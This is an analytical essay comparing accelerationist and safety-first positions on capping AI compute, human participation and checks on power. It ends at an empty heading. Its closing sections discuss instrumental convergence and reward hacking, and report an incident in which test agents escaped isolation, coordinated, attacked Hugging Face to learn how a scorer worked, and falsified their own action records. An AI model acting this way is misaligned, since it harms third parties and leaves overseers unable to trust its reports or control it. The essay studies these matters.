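# Accelerationist and Safety-First Positions on Limiting AI Compute, Human Participation and Checks on Power

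## What the dispute is about and who takes part

People who build, fund and study artificial intelligence disagree about how fast it should advance and whether governments should cap the computing power used for it. Accelerationists hold that AI should advance as fast as possible and that deliberately slowing it does net harm. Safety-first writers hold that development should go no faster than people can show it is safe, even if that delays large benefits. The dispute over speed also involves worries that most people will lose any real part in what happens and that someone will end up with power nobody else can check.

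In March 2026, two well-known figures in the dispute, Vitalik Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, debated on a podcast, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Buterin founded Ethereum, a blockchain network. Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", runs the hardware start-up Extropic and founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that treats faster technological growth as a goal.

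Buterin's side of the dispute circulated mostly through a short summary by the crypto news outlet PANews, which Coinlive republished. By that account, Buterin does not oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work, but thinks it safer to reach it in eight years than in four. He argued that a four-year delay is worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay is not. He also held that computing power alone cannot speed up the paths that take real account of human involvement and individual circumstances, and he pointed to American cities where some residents build advanced technology while others are homeless. He doubted whether humanity can choose the eight-year path.

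This is a paraphrase of a few sentences from a long conversation, so it is better evidence of what Buterin prefers than of why he prefers it. It doesn't estimate how much danger the extra four years would remove, so it is hard to tell at what point between four and four hundred years he thinks waiting stops being worthwhile. His closing doubt also matters a good deal, because preferring a slower path doesn't provide a way to take it.

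Accounts of Verdon's side are less detailed. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, citing another outlet's report, attributes to him the view that broad, competitive progress is the best antidote to monopoly. The article quotes neither man directly, so I would treat this view as a rough statement of the usual e/acc position.

The show spent about eight minutes on whether to slow AI down and about eighteen on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines. The investment firm behind the podcast rebroadcast the episode in April under the title *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The host, Eddy Lazzarin, was hardly a neutral moderator, since he is the chief technology officer of the firm's crypto arm and has recorded another episode titled "The Case Against an AI Pause".

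### The basic terms

A modern AI system is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. During training, computers run the program on huge amounts of data and change the settings a little at a time to improve its output. Compute is the computing power used to train a system or to run it afterwards.

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. The number 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros. A thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips would need a little over one day.

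A compute limit is a legal or technical ceiling on the compute used in one training run or on the chips one party may hold or run. A pause is a temporary stop to training or deploying more capable systems, either chosen by a company or required by law. Unlike a pause, a compute limit leaves room for algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute, so systems can still become more capable even if no one exceeds the limit.

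Superintelligence is a system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, which matters more as the system becomes more capable. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, which includes a world where everyone survives but nobody has any say. Buterin warned of both in *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (2025), the Chinese edition of one of his essays, writing that superintelligent AI could bring either catastrophe or an irreversible loss of human power if people build it the wrong way.

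### The range of positions

E/acc is at the fast end of the dispute. Verdon bases it on an argument from thermodynamics, and Hsu interviewed him in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, under chapter headings such as "Accelerate or Die". Verdon had earlier debated Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. According to a listener's notes, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, he eventually granted that it is possible that some technologies should be banned. The listener, who leaned towards e/acc in practice, was irritated by how long the answer took. The concession commits Verdon to very little, but it does turn the disagreement into one about whether AI is one of those technologies.

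Many people who favour speed do not base their case on physics. The investor Marc Andreessen argued for speed in his "techno-optimist manifesto", which Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, summarised as a call for renewed enthusiasm about technology, with markets and capitalism as the means of building it. Buterin counted the economists Robin Hanson, Joshua Gans and Noah Smith among the more positive respondents, though a positive response does not by itself show that they want maximum speed.

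Other opponents of a pause object mainly to its timing. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause because he considers a "software-only singularity" unlikely in the next three years. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better systems use the same chips more efficiently, which leads to still better systems, and the loop might compress ten years of progress into six months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of this happening within three years at 10 to 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50 percent. He thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI unless someone substantially slows the AI companies.

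Buterin's own position is known as d/acc, where the "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. He agrees with Andreessen that technology can make the future vastly better, but adds that direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead in the right direction. In the later essay he gave two tests for what to speed up. A technology should improve people's ability to defend themselves more than their ability to do harm, and it should spread power instead of handing it to a small elite that decides right and wrong for everybody. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to posts. Some investors have taken up the idea. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin on its podcast, advertised a start-up programme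 for defensive technologies that pays founders' living costs for twelve weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

Some heads of the leading laboratories also want frontier AI to advance more slowly, while their companies continue to build it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for the industry to pace itself, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has agreed.

The strictest safety-first position is to halt AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in *TIME* that a pause would not be enough and that all such development should be shut down. In practice that means a treaty backed by force. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Liron Shapira, host of the debate show *Doom Debates*, defended an international treaty, adopted by vote, which states would enforce against violators "up to and including airstrikes" as a last resort. He argued that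 any serious treaty works this way and that nobody suffers violence unless somebody first breaks the agreement. His guest John Alioto, an AI engineer, replied that Yudkowsky's article amounted to violent rhetoric and that Shapira was misstating it. They also argued over countries that never sign, where Shapira's comparison with ordinary law is weakest because a country that has not joined a treaty has not agreed to its penalties.

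### From 2022 to 2026

The e/acc movement took shape in 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky's article appeared the same month, and Andreessen's manifesto came out that October. In November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and soon had to take him back. Buterin published his first d/acc essay on 27 November and the follow-up in January 2025. His debate with Verdon came out on 25 March 2026. That spring an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Both Shapira and the accelerationist he was about to interview condemned the attack. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, and the conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil followed in November.

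### Speed, participation and the power to stop

People in this debate disagree about three separate questions: how fast AI development should go, who takes part, and who can stop it. Someone's answer to the first is a poor guide to their answers to the others, so placing people on a line from "fast" to "halt" is convenient but hides much of what they disagree about.

Human participation here means that people keep a real part in AI research, in economic life and in the decision whether to build more powerful systems. Two accelerationists whom Shapira interviewed agree about speed but differ widely on participation. Ben Goertzel, who helped to organise AGI as a research field, wants AGI sooner than the present laboratories would deliver it, and he wants its development decentralised, with no single company or state in charge. He expects AGI in 2029 and superintelligence within months of that.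 In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he admitted to Shapira that he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would very probably converge on compassionate values, and had not quite managed it. The writer who calls himself Lumpenspace is just as keen on speed. He gives a 30 percent chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity, and Shapira's introduction to *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* describes him as fine with that. Goertzel would count an outcome without people as a failure of his programme, whereas Lumpenspace may see it as a success.

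A slower pace doesn't secure participation either. The heads of a few laboratories could agree among themselves to slow down, and everyone else would have no more say than before. People can also give up their part voluntarily, through habit. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the risk of relying too much on AI, and what Buterin calls "sanctuary technology", systems that offer safety and coordination without taking away a person's freedom to act. Eight years of steadily growing dependence could leave people with less of a role than four years without it. Buterin has objected on similar grounds to software that acts entirely by itself. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on "Sovereign AI" as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reported that when a developer announced an AI that supports itself financially, improves itself and copies itself without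 a human, Buterin answered that giving AI more autonomy without strong alignment to people could increase the risk to everyone.

Checks on power are arrangements that let others refuse, correct or remove whoever controls powerful AI. OpenAI's board had such a power on paper in 2023 and used it to dismiss the chief executive, but the check failed. Fortune (2023) quoted Buterin's verdict that the structure looked like "an abject failure", in which five unelected people decided on the basis of secret information and explained nothing until employees threatened to leave in large numbers. His complaint combines two faults. The board answered to no one, which is a reason to distrust it even if its judgement was sound. It also could not enforce its decision, because the staff had more leverage than the directors. A check can have either fault without the other, and a better-designed board would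 have to avoid both.

Buterin's later proposal more clearly separates the power to stop AI development from the choice of its speed. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. According to *Vitalik* (Brenda, 2026), an anonymous repost and so weak evidence for the details, Buterin said he would prefer a global "pause button" that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent at a critical moment. A moratorium on construction slows growth from the first day but leaves existing chips running. The button would not affect the pace until someone pressed it, and would then act on existing chips. Support for the button could depend on trust in whoever controls it, so an accelerationist could accept it in principle and a safety-first writer could reject it.

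That kind of trust may explain more of the disagreement than any forecast does. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin and Buterin discussed whether disputes over AI regulation are less about AI than about whether a person fears anarchy or totalitarianism more. Forecasts matter too, as Erdil and Kokotajlo show. Those two disagree about when to slow down, but in talking to Patel they largely agreed that society needs a sensible plan in the meantime, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence is going to require a global treaty.

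## The argument that faster progress is better

Accelerationists base their case for faster progress on physics, the lives that technology saves, and competition between rivals. A flaw in one of these arguments doesn't affect the other two. Some accelerationists also say it would be no loss if machines eventually replaced humanity.

### The argument from physics

Verdon announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out its foundations in a list of short points. The list leaves one step of the argument unstated, which appears here as premise 4.

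1. Physical law makes some futures exponentially more probable than others, namely those in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to do work).
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are successive arrangements of matter that do this.
3. So physical law favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations that use more energy.
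4. People ought to help bring about the futures that physical law favours.
5. So people ought to speed up the growth of civilisation and the technology behind it.

The first premise draws on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who started from a theorem about small systems that exchange heat with their surroundings. The theorem compares the probability that a system follows some path with the probability that it follows the same path backwards:

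P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the system gives off on the forward path, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant of nature. If Q is ten times kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, so changes that give off a lot of heat very rarely reverse. England proposed that such changes can therefore accumulate when an outside source keeps feeding energy into matter. The matter may then come to look well suited to absorbing energy from that source. He called this dissipative adaptation.

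It is an interesting proposal about how lifelike order might begin, but premise 1 claims much more. The ratio compares a change with its reversal. To compare two different futures, a physicist would also need to know how easily matter can reach each of them. The theorem also doesn't determine how fast a favoured change will happen. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature and ordinary pressure, yet it doesn't noticeably turn into graphite. This gap matters because the movement's central claim is about speed. Premise 2 then applies the physics of molecules to companies and states, which the notes call "meta-organisms", by analogy and without a calculation.

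Even if all the physics were right, the conclusion would not follow without premise 4. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* moves from what happens to what ought to happen when, after describing how civilisation captures energy, it says that one goal of e/acc is to "help its acceleration rather than attempt to decelerate it". It doesn't explain why a tendency in matter should be anybody's goal. Its account of what happens to the energy also changes. At first, matter converts free energy into entropy, but by the time the paper mentions following the "will of the universe", civilisations are converting it into utility. A forest fire produces a great deal of entropy and very little utility, so the physics can't provide the more attractive goal, which is utility.

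A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because he believes the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor is right that dead bodies return nutrients to the soil, but that gives him no reason to withhold treatment.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a critic reports that supporters answer this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This argument from inevitability undermines the movement as much as it helps it. If the outcome and its timing are both fixed, nobody needs to accelerate anything. If people can bring the outcome forward, they can presumably also delay it, and supporters need another reason to prefer that it come sooner.

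A better reply can be built from two other claims in the notes: that life and intelligence are a very special state of matter, and that sustaining them will require energy and resources from beyond the solar system. This reply replaces premise 4 with a value that many people share, that life and intelligence are worth preserving. Growth is then a means to that end, because people need energy to sustain whatever they care about, and a civilisation that stands still may not last. This argument is respectable and largely doesn't need the physics, but it limits growth in a way the original did not, since growth that destroys life and intelligence can't be justified as a way to preserve them.

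### The argument from lives saved

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, makes a case that owes almost nothing to thermodynamics:

1. Growth makes lives longer and better, and technology is its only lasting source, because developed countries are losing population and natural resources have limits.
2. AI is a universal problem solver that could prevent many common kinds of death, from car crashes and pandemics to friendly fire in war.
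3. Slowing AI delays this help, and people die during the delay whom it would have saved.
4. So slowing AI costs lives, and those deaths are "a form of murder".

The historical part of this argument is strong. Andreessen cites vaccines, the Green Revolution in farming, electric light and indoor heating, and few safety-first writers would want to give any of them up. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value, with the rest going to everyone else. This is good evidence against the view that innovation mainly enriches innovators. But the estimate is an average over technologies that the economy absorbed, and it measures who gets the gains, so it can't be used to judge how likely a new technology is to do enormous harm.

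Andreessen's claim about murder attracted most of the attention. Business Insider's *Slowing down on AI will cause preventable deaths* (2023) kept close to his wording, while 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* exaggerated it. Andreessen objects to "any deceleration", so his claim would not apply to a rule that made AI safer without slowing it.

The charge that delaying AI causes deaths holds only if the delayed AI would have saved those lives. A cap on the largest training runs would leave existing medical systems in use, and new drugs would still have to go through laboratories and clinical trials, so delaying AI by a year may delay cures by less than a year. It may also delay them by more than a year, if better AI would speed up the laboratory work. The number of deaths a year's delay would cause is a separate calculation.

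The argument also holds only if faster progress doesn't kill more people than it saves. If preventing a life-saving AI is a form of murder, as Andreessen says, then an accelerationist who rushes out a system that kills people has done something at least as bad.

The argument also moves from letting people die to killing them. Most people think these are different, and murder in law ordinarily requires intent or something close to it. Accelerationists have a good answer to part of this objection. Someone who bans a technology stops other people from carrying out a rescue, so he is more than a bystander, just as a man who cuts a rescuer's rope has done more than fail to help. But if a port official holds back a ship full of medicine because she has reason to think there is a bomb on board, patients may die while she searches it. Whether she did wrong depends on how good her reason was and how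 long she took, and nobody would call her a murderer if the reason was good.

So the accusation depends on an estimate of the danger, which the manifesto doesn't give. Andreessen instead lists "existential risk" among the names of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign". His best supporting case is nuclear power. Many countries held back from building reactors, burned coal instead and suffered more air pollution. He blames this on the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait for evidence of its safety. The case shows that caution can cause deaths that go uncounted, but not that it usually does. And even a severe reactor accident leaves most of the world intact, which an existential catastrophe would not.

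Accelerationists can reply that deaths from disease are certain while an AI catastrophe is a conjecture, but the claim that AI would prevent those deaths is also a forecast. The two forecasts are connected, because an AI able to cure most diseases would have to be extremely capable, and extreme capability is what worries safety-first writers. Someone who expects less capable systems can dismiss the danger fairly easily, but must also expect them to save fewer lives.

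### The argument from competition

According to Andreessen, technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". Beff Jezos and bayeslord make a broader claim, that more intelligent systems give an advantage to any organisation that uses them and will therefore spread. Put together, and applied to a country or company that is thinking of slowing down, the argument looks like this:

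1. Whoever has the more capable AI will outcompete whoever has the less capable AI.
2. If one developer slows down, another will build the more capable system anyway.
3. So slowing down changes who builds it and does not stop anyone from building it.
4. The rivals who would win are worse than the developer who slowed.
5. So a responsible developer should not slow down.

This argument from inevitability is more serious than the physical one because it requires only that no single party can stop the process. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or wait. Each scores 3 if both wait and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, scoring 4 instead of 3 if the other waits and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. But if both race, both score 2 when they could have scored 3. An accelerationist is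 right that waiting alone is a mistake in this situation, but both developers also have a reason to want an enforceable agreement to wait.

The scores also assume that the racer benefits from winning. Suppose instead that racing carries a serious risk of a disaster that hits everyone, so that a lone racer scores 2, the party who waited scores 0, and two racers score 1 each. Waiting is then better if the other side waits, 3 against 2, and racing is better only if the other side races. Each developer mainly needs assurance that the other will wait. The risk of disaster also weakens premise 4, because it matters much less who builds a system that nobody can control.

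Accelerationists answer that no one will ever be assured that rivals are keeping to a limit, because rivals cheat and governments sign agreements they don't mean to keep. Their usual example is China. They may well be right, but the claim depends on who the rivals are and how their compliance is checked, and it could hold for some kinds of limit and not others. Even if it is true, the leading developer could use some of its lead to work on safety, provided it knows how large the lead is.

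E/acc's founders also see competition as the way a civilisation learns. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they paraphrase as: a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness among its members. If every member is equally fit, selection can't change the average. They infer that rules which make everyone behave alike slow learning, and that planners at the top will always have poorer information than the people they direct. A mistake at the top also affects everyone below.

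This is a good argument against uniform rules, especially rules written early, when people know little. But it supports variety more than speed, and a few companies training similar systems at enormous cost don't provide much variety. Selection also works only if some participants survive each failure. People can learn from a company's bankruptcy because other companies remain, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone.

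### What Verdon conceded to Leahy

Verdon defended several of these claims against Leahy in *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, a three-hour conversation that the machine learning podcast ML Street Talk released on 3 February 2024. The chapter list shows about 15 minutes on whether any technology should be banned. The discussion of AI itself begins after an hour, and existential risk appears as a heading only in the last half-hour.

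Verdon had granted that a ban could sometimes be right, but he refused to apply this to AI. According to the listener's notes in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, Leahy argued that society needed better policy and institutions, and Verdon replied that "we should do all that" but that it was "far too early". Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. Verdon would say only that it wasn't now, and Leahy shouted that Verdon didn't have a plan.

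The refusal leaves Verdon's position incomplete. Anyone who accepts that some technologies should be banned, and that AI might one day be one of them, needs some idea of what evidence would settle whether to ban it. The listener thought the demand unreasonable and compared it to asking for a date by which to stop overpopulation on Mars. A commenter who sided with Leahy instead compared AI to a comet with a 10 percent chance of striking the Earth in a hundred years. Nobody would wait until the comet was overhead to prepare. The comet is the better comparison if preparation takes a long time, and Mars is the better one if the warning signs will be clear and early. The two debaters never settled which comparison fits AI.

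The podcast also discussed leaded petrol, which is a useful case for both sides. As an accelerationist would predict, governments eventually banned it and the world recovered well enough to learn from the experience, but by then it had poisoned people for decades.

Leahy's main argument was that a civilisation that keeps rolling dice without removing the deadly faces will eventually roll one. If each roll carried a 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of getting through a hundred rolls would be about 37 percent. The listener objected that nobody proposes to keep rolling regardless, and that people can slow down when the danger appears. That objection works only if the danger appears before the fatal roll. The listener's stronger complaint was that Leahy assumed AI was one of the deadly faces, which was the point in dispute.

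Verdon conceded more about values than e/acc's slogans would suggest. Leahy said he cared about puppies, happiness and friendship, and Verdon asked why, suggesting that people like friendship because they evolved to. The challenge has some force, because Leahy would need to explain why his values have more authority than growth. But Verdon derives the value of growth from the same evolutionary process, so if that origin discredits friendship, it also discredits growth. When Verdon said that e/acc aims to maximise free energy and not entropy, Leahy asked whether it should then want to trigger false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which space drops to a lower energy state and everything in it is destroyed. Verdon briefly acknowledged that he valued things other than growth and free energy for their own sake, which makes it hard for him to object in principle to trading some growth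 for them.

### Machines as successors

Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They say that only part of the movement, including Verdon, holds the stronger view that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars, and that people should help it do so. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe. They add that we would not exist if every species in our ancestry had been afraid of the species that evolved from it.

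This argument contains a serious ethical idea. If a mind's experiences and understanding are what matter, it is hard to see why it must be made of flesh, and many people already accept that their descendants will be very different from them. The comparison with evolution supports the argument less than intended, because our ancestors never chose their successors and a new species can evolve without the old one dying out. People can welcome new kinds of mind and still object to being replaced by them.

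A more troubling possibility is that the successors would have no experiences at all, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy the stars. The notes dismiss this by claiming that "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. They give no evidence for this claim, and it isn't obvious, since a system might win contracts or wars without feeling anything. The moral case for successors depends mostly on this premise, which is also its least supported.

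The idea is older than e/acc. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land wrote of capitalism bringing about artificial superintelligence and the end of the human species. The notes acknowledge his account of capitalism as a form of intelligence. Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile commentary on an Aeon essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, reports Lê's view that Land's ideas differ radically from today's prevailing accelerationism. Lê says Land starts from human narcissism and argues that it makes no sense to put humanity at the centre of things, because everyone dies and no human value truly survives. But people who know they will die still care what happens to their grandchildren.

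Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but reverses its meaning. His manifesto asserts, without arguing for it, that the machine "works for us" and that humans have always been and will remain the masters of technology. Land's forecast is closer to that of the safety-first writers, since he also expects the process to escape human control, but unlike them he doesn't mind. In *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?*, a commenter suspected that a hard-line member of the movement would regard love, friendship and the wish to survive as humanity's rebellion against the universe's true goal. Anyone who holds that view disagrees with Andreessen about the purpose of progress, even if they agree about its speed.

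This wing of accelerationism was active again in 2026. il Giornale's *Illuminismo oscuro* (2026) reported that Wolf Tivy, a former editor of the magazine Palladium, had brought Land to a gathering in San Francisco early that year. Tivy calls his philosophy xeno-humanism and wants people to stop treating humanity as the moral standard. He promised on X to declare war on the human race on 15 August, at a conference called "The Problem of Humanity".

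### How the case has changed since

Verdon still argues from physics. According to the chapter list that a16z crypto published, his 2026 debate with Buterin spent more than twenty minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation before reaching "the core disagreement". But he has added a political theme. By December 2024, the headline question in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) was whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", a right to the technology modelled on the American right to bear arms. Supporters also vary in how seriously they take the founding notes. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* calls them the most interesting of the movement's early texts, but its author describes himself as more moderate in practice.

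Critics have focused on who benefits from faster progress. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* called both e/acc and its rival movement, effective altruism, a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. Verdon's company had raised about $14 million to develop chips for running AI, and Andreessen is a venture capitalist, so both stand to gain from faster progress. Their financial interest is a reason to check their premises carefully, but it doesn't make any of them false.

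By September 2026 the humanitarian argument had reached people who may never have heard of e/acc. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (Maréchal, 2026) argues that the beliefs behind the race to AGI are no longer confined to the fringes of the technology industry. Maréchal's example is SpaceX, whose pitch to investors that June relied heavily on the claim that the industry was about to create AGI or superintelligence. As she describes the idea, such a system could solve all of humanity's problems, so building it as fast as possible, with whatever resources it takes, is a moral imperative. The share offering is good evidence that this idea appeals to investors, but not that it is correct.

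The most careful recent opponents of a pause make no such promise. Erdil's forecast about a software-only singularity is the kind of answer Leahy had asked Verdon for. Erdil gives a probability and says what to watch, which commits him to changing his mind if AI research starts to speed up in the way he considers unlikely.

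## The argument that catastrophic risk justifies limits

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon AI might speed up its own development. The safety-first case also depends on what would happen next, and especially on whether people could correct a system far more capable than they are. The argument that they could not runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence may pursue goals that nobody intended.
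2. No known method rules this out.
3. If such a system took control, people could not take it back.
4. So people can't learn to build such systems safely by letting one fail and then fixing the fault, which is how they learned to build bridges and aircraft.
5. So nobody should build one without good evidence beforehand that it is safe, and governments should limit development until that evidence exists.

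### Why trial and error might not work

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a detailed version of this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They start from the fact that engineers don't write a modern AI system's goals and can't edit them into a trained system, which has hundreds of billions or even trillions of settings. Training rewards whatever scores well, so a system may learn to do what its designers wanted or to get the score by any means available. The two look the same until the system finds a way to get the score without doing the task.

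Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed a theory called instrumental convergence to explain why an unintended goal could be dangerous even if it sounds harmless. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, controls plenty of resources and prevents anyone from changing the goal. A system whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi would have a reason to take over more computers and stop people from switching it off. Scher and colleagues think a system could cause human extinction either by killing people to stop them from building a rival or as a side effect of something else it is doing.

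Amodei distrusts this kind of theory. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom quotes Amodei's complaint that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. Haggstrom replies that Amodei should explain which step fails instead of appealing to experience. Amodei's complaint is a good reason to doubt a confident prediction of disaster. But if behaviour is that hard to predict, nobody should be confident that a much more capable system would be safe either. Step 1 claims only that such a system *may* pursue unintended goals.

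Scher and colleagues support step 2 by pointing to easier problems that developers haven't solved. Users can still word their requests so that a system produces material its developer tried to block. Systems also cheat on tasks and lie to users, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. The first problem is fairly weak evidence, because a system that users can trick doesn't necessarily have goals of its own. Cheating is more relevant, because a system that cheats is already pursuing a score in a way its designers didn't want.

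Step 3 separates this danger from most others. Scher and colleagues also worry about mass unemployment, war, engineered diseases and police states, but they think humanity could probably survive all of these. After a failure, people can investigate what went wrong, change the law and rebuild, as they did after leaded petrol, but not if the failure has killed them or left them permanently powerless.

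Developers could still learn a lot by practising on weaker systems, so step 4 is too strong if it means that trial and error teaches them nothing. But a weak system can't take over, whatever its goals, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could. At some point, a method that has worked only on systems people can stop has to work the first time on one they can't. This is less worrying the more closely the two systems resemble each other. The difference between them may be small if capability rises gradually, but it would probably be very large in a software-only singularity.

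Even the most careful developer can't remove the danger alone because, as MIRI points out, a single reckless project could undo everyone else's restraint. If ten projects each had an independent 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 26 percent.

### Near-certainty or a few per cent

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the version of the argument in which catastrophe is nearly certain. Scher and colleagues summarise their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as arguing that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding leads to human extinction. The claim is conditional, so it allows that people might avoid this outcome by not building superintelligence or by finding better methods first.

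If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the benefits of superintelligence are no reason to build it soon, because nobody would live to enjoy them. This argument for a halt is simple, but it requires near-certainty at every step. The failures that Scher and colleagues list show that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, but not that every attempt would fail. Engineers have sometimes made things work before anyone understood why, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think this could hardly ever happen with superintelligence.

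The moderate form of the argument requires a much lower probability of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments routinely require strict precautions against far less likely and less serious dangers, such as those in the nuclear industry. Others would say the same of a few percent. No regulator would license a power station with a 3 percent chance of killing eight billion people, which amounts to 240 million expected deaths.

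This form of the argument has two weak points. The estimate of a few percent needs its own support, since a frightening conclusion isn't 3 percent likely just because nobody has refuted the argument for it. A limit also has to reduce the danger, and waiting ten years doesn't help if it leaves a 3 percent risk unchanged. Scher and colleagues would use the time, potentially decades, for research. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and broadly agree that their methods work. That is a sensible use of the time, though the researchers would have to learn about dangerous systems mostly by studying less capable ones.

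Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and he argues that people alive today could have good reason to accept a fairly large risk. Haggstrom objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a step. This objection applies even if the odds are good, just as a surgeon needs a patient's permission for an operation that will probably succeed.

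### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, programs that work through a long task without a person directing each step, and intended to keep them apart from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the testing organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

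The agents were trying to pass the test, but many had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

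This is good evidence for a limited version of step 1. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and some went ahead after noting in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced it. Some agents refused to take part, but METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

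Agents had also falsified the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined. The falsifications it found were small and fairly obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But METR's investigators were reading those same transcripts, so they could not rule out having missed more skilful falsifications.

None of this shows that the agents wanted power over people or would have killed to get it. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the main model. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they called often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded several questions directly relevant to extinction risk, including whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training produced the behaviour.

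The failure was also reversible. OpenAI shut the agents down, locked away the main model and paused some of its training. But the company took a long time to understand the problem. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know that the message board existed. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. People did learn from this failure, but they had about two months to do so, and the agents weren't trying to hide.

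### Other evidence from 2026

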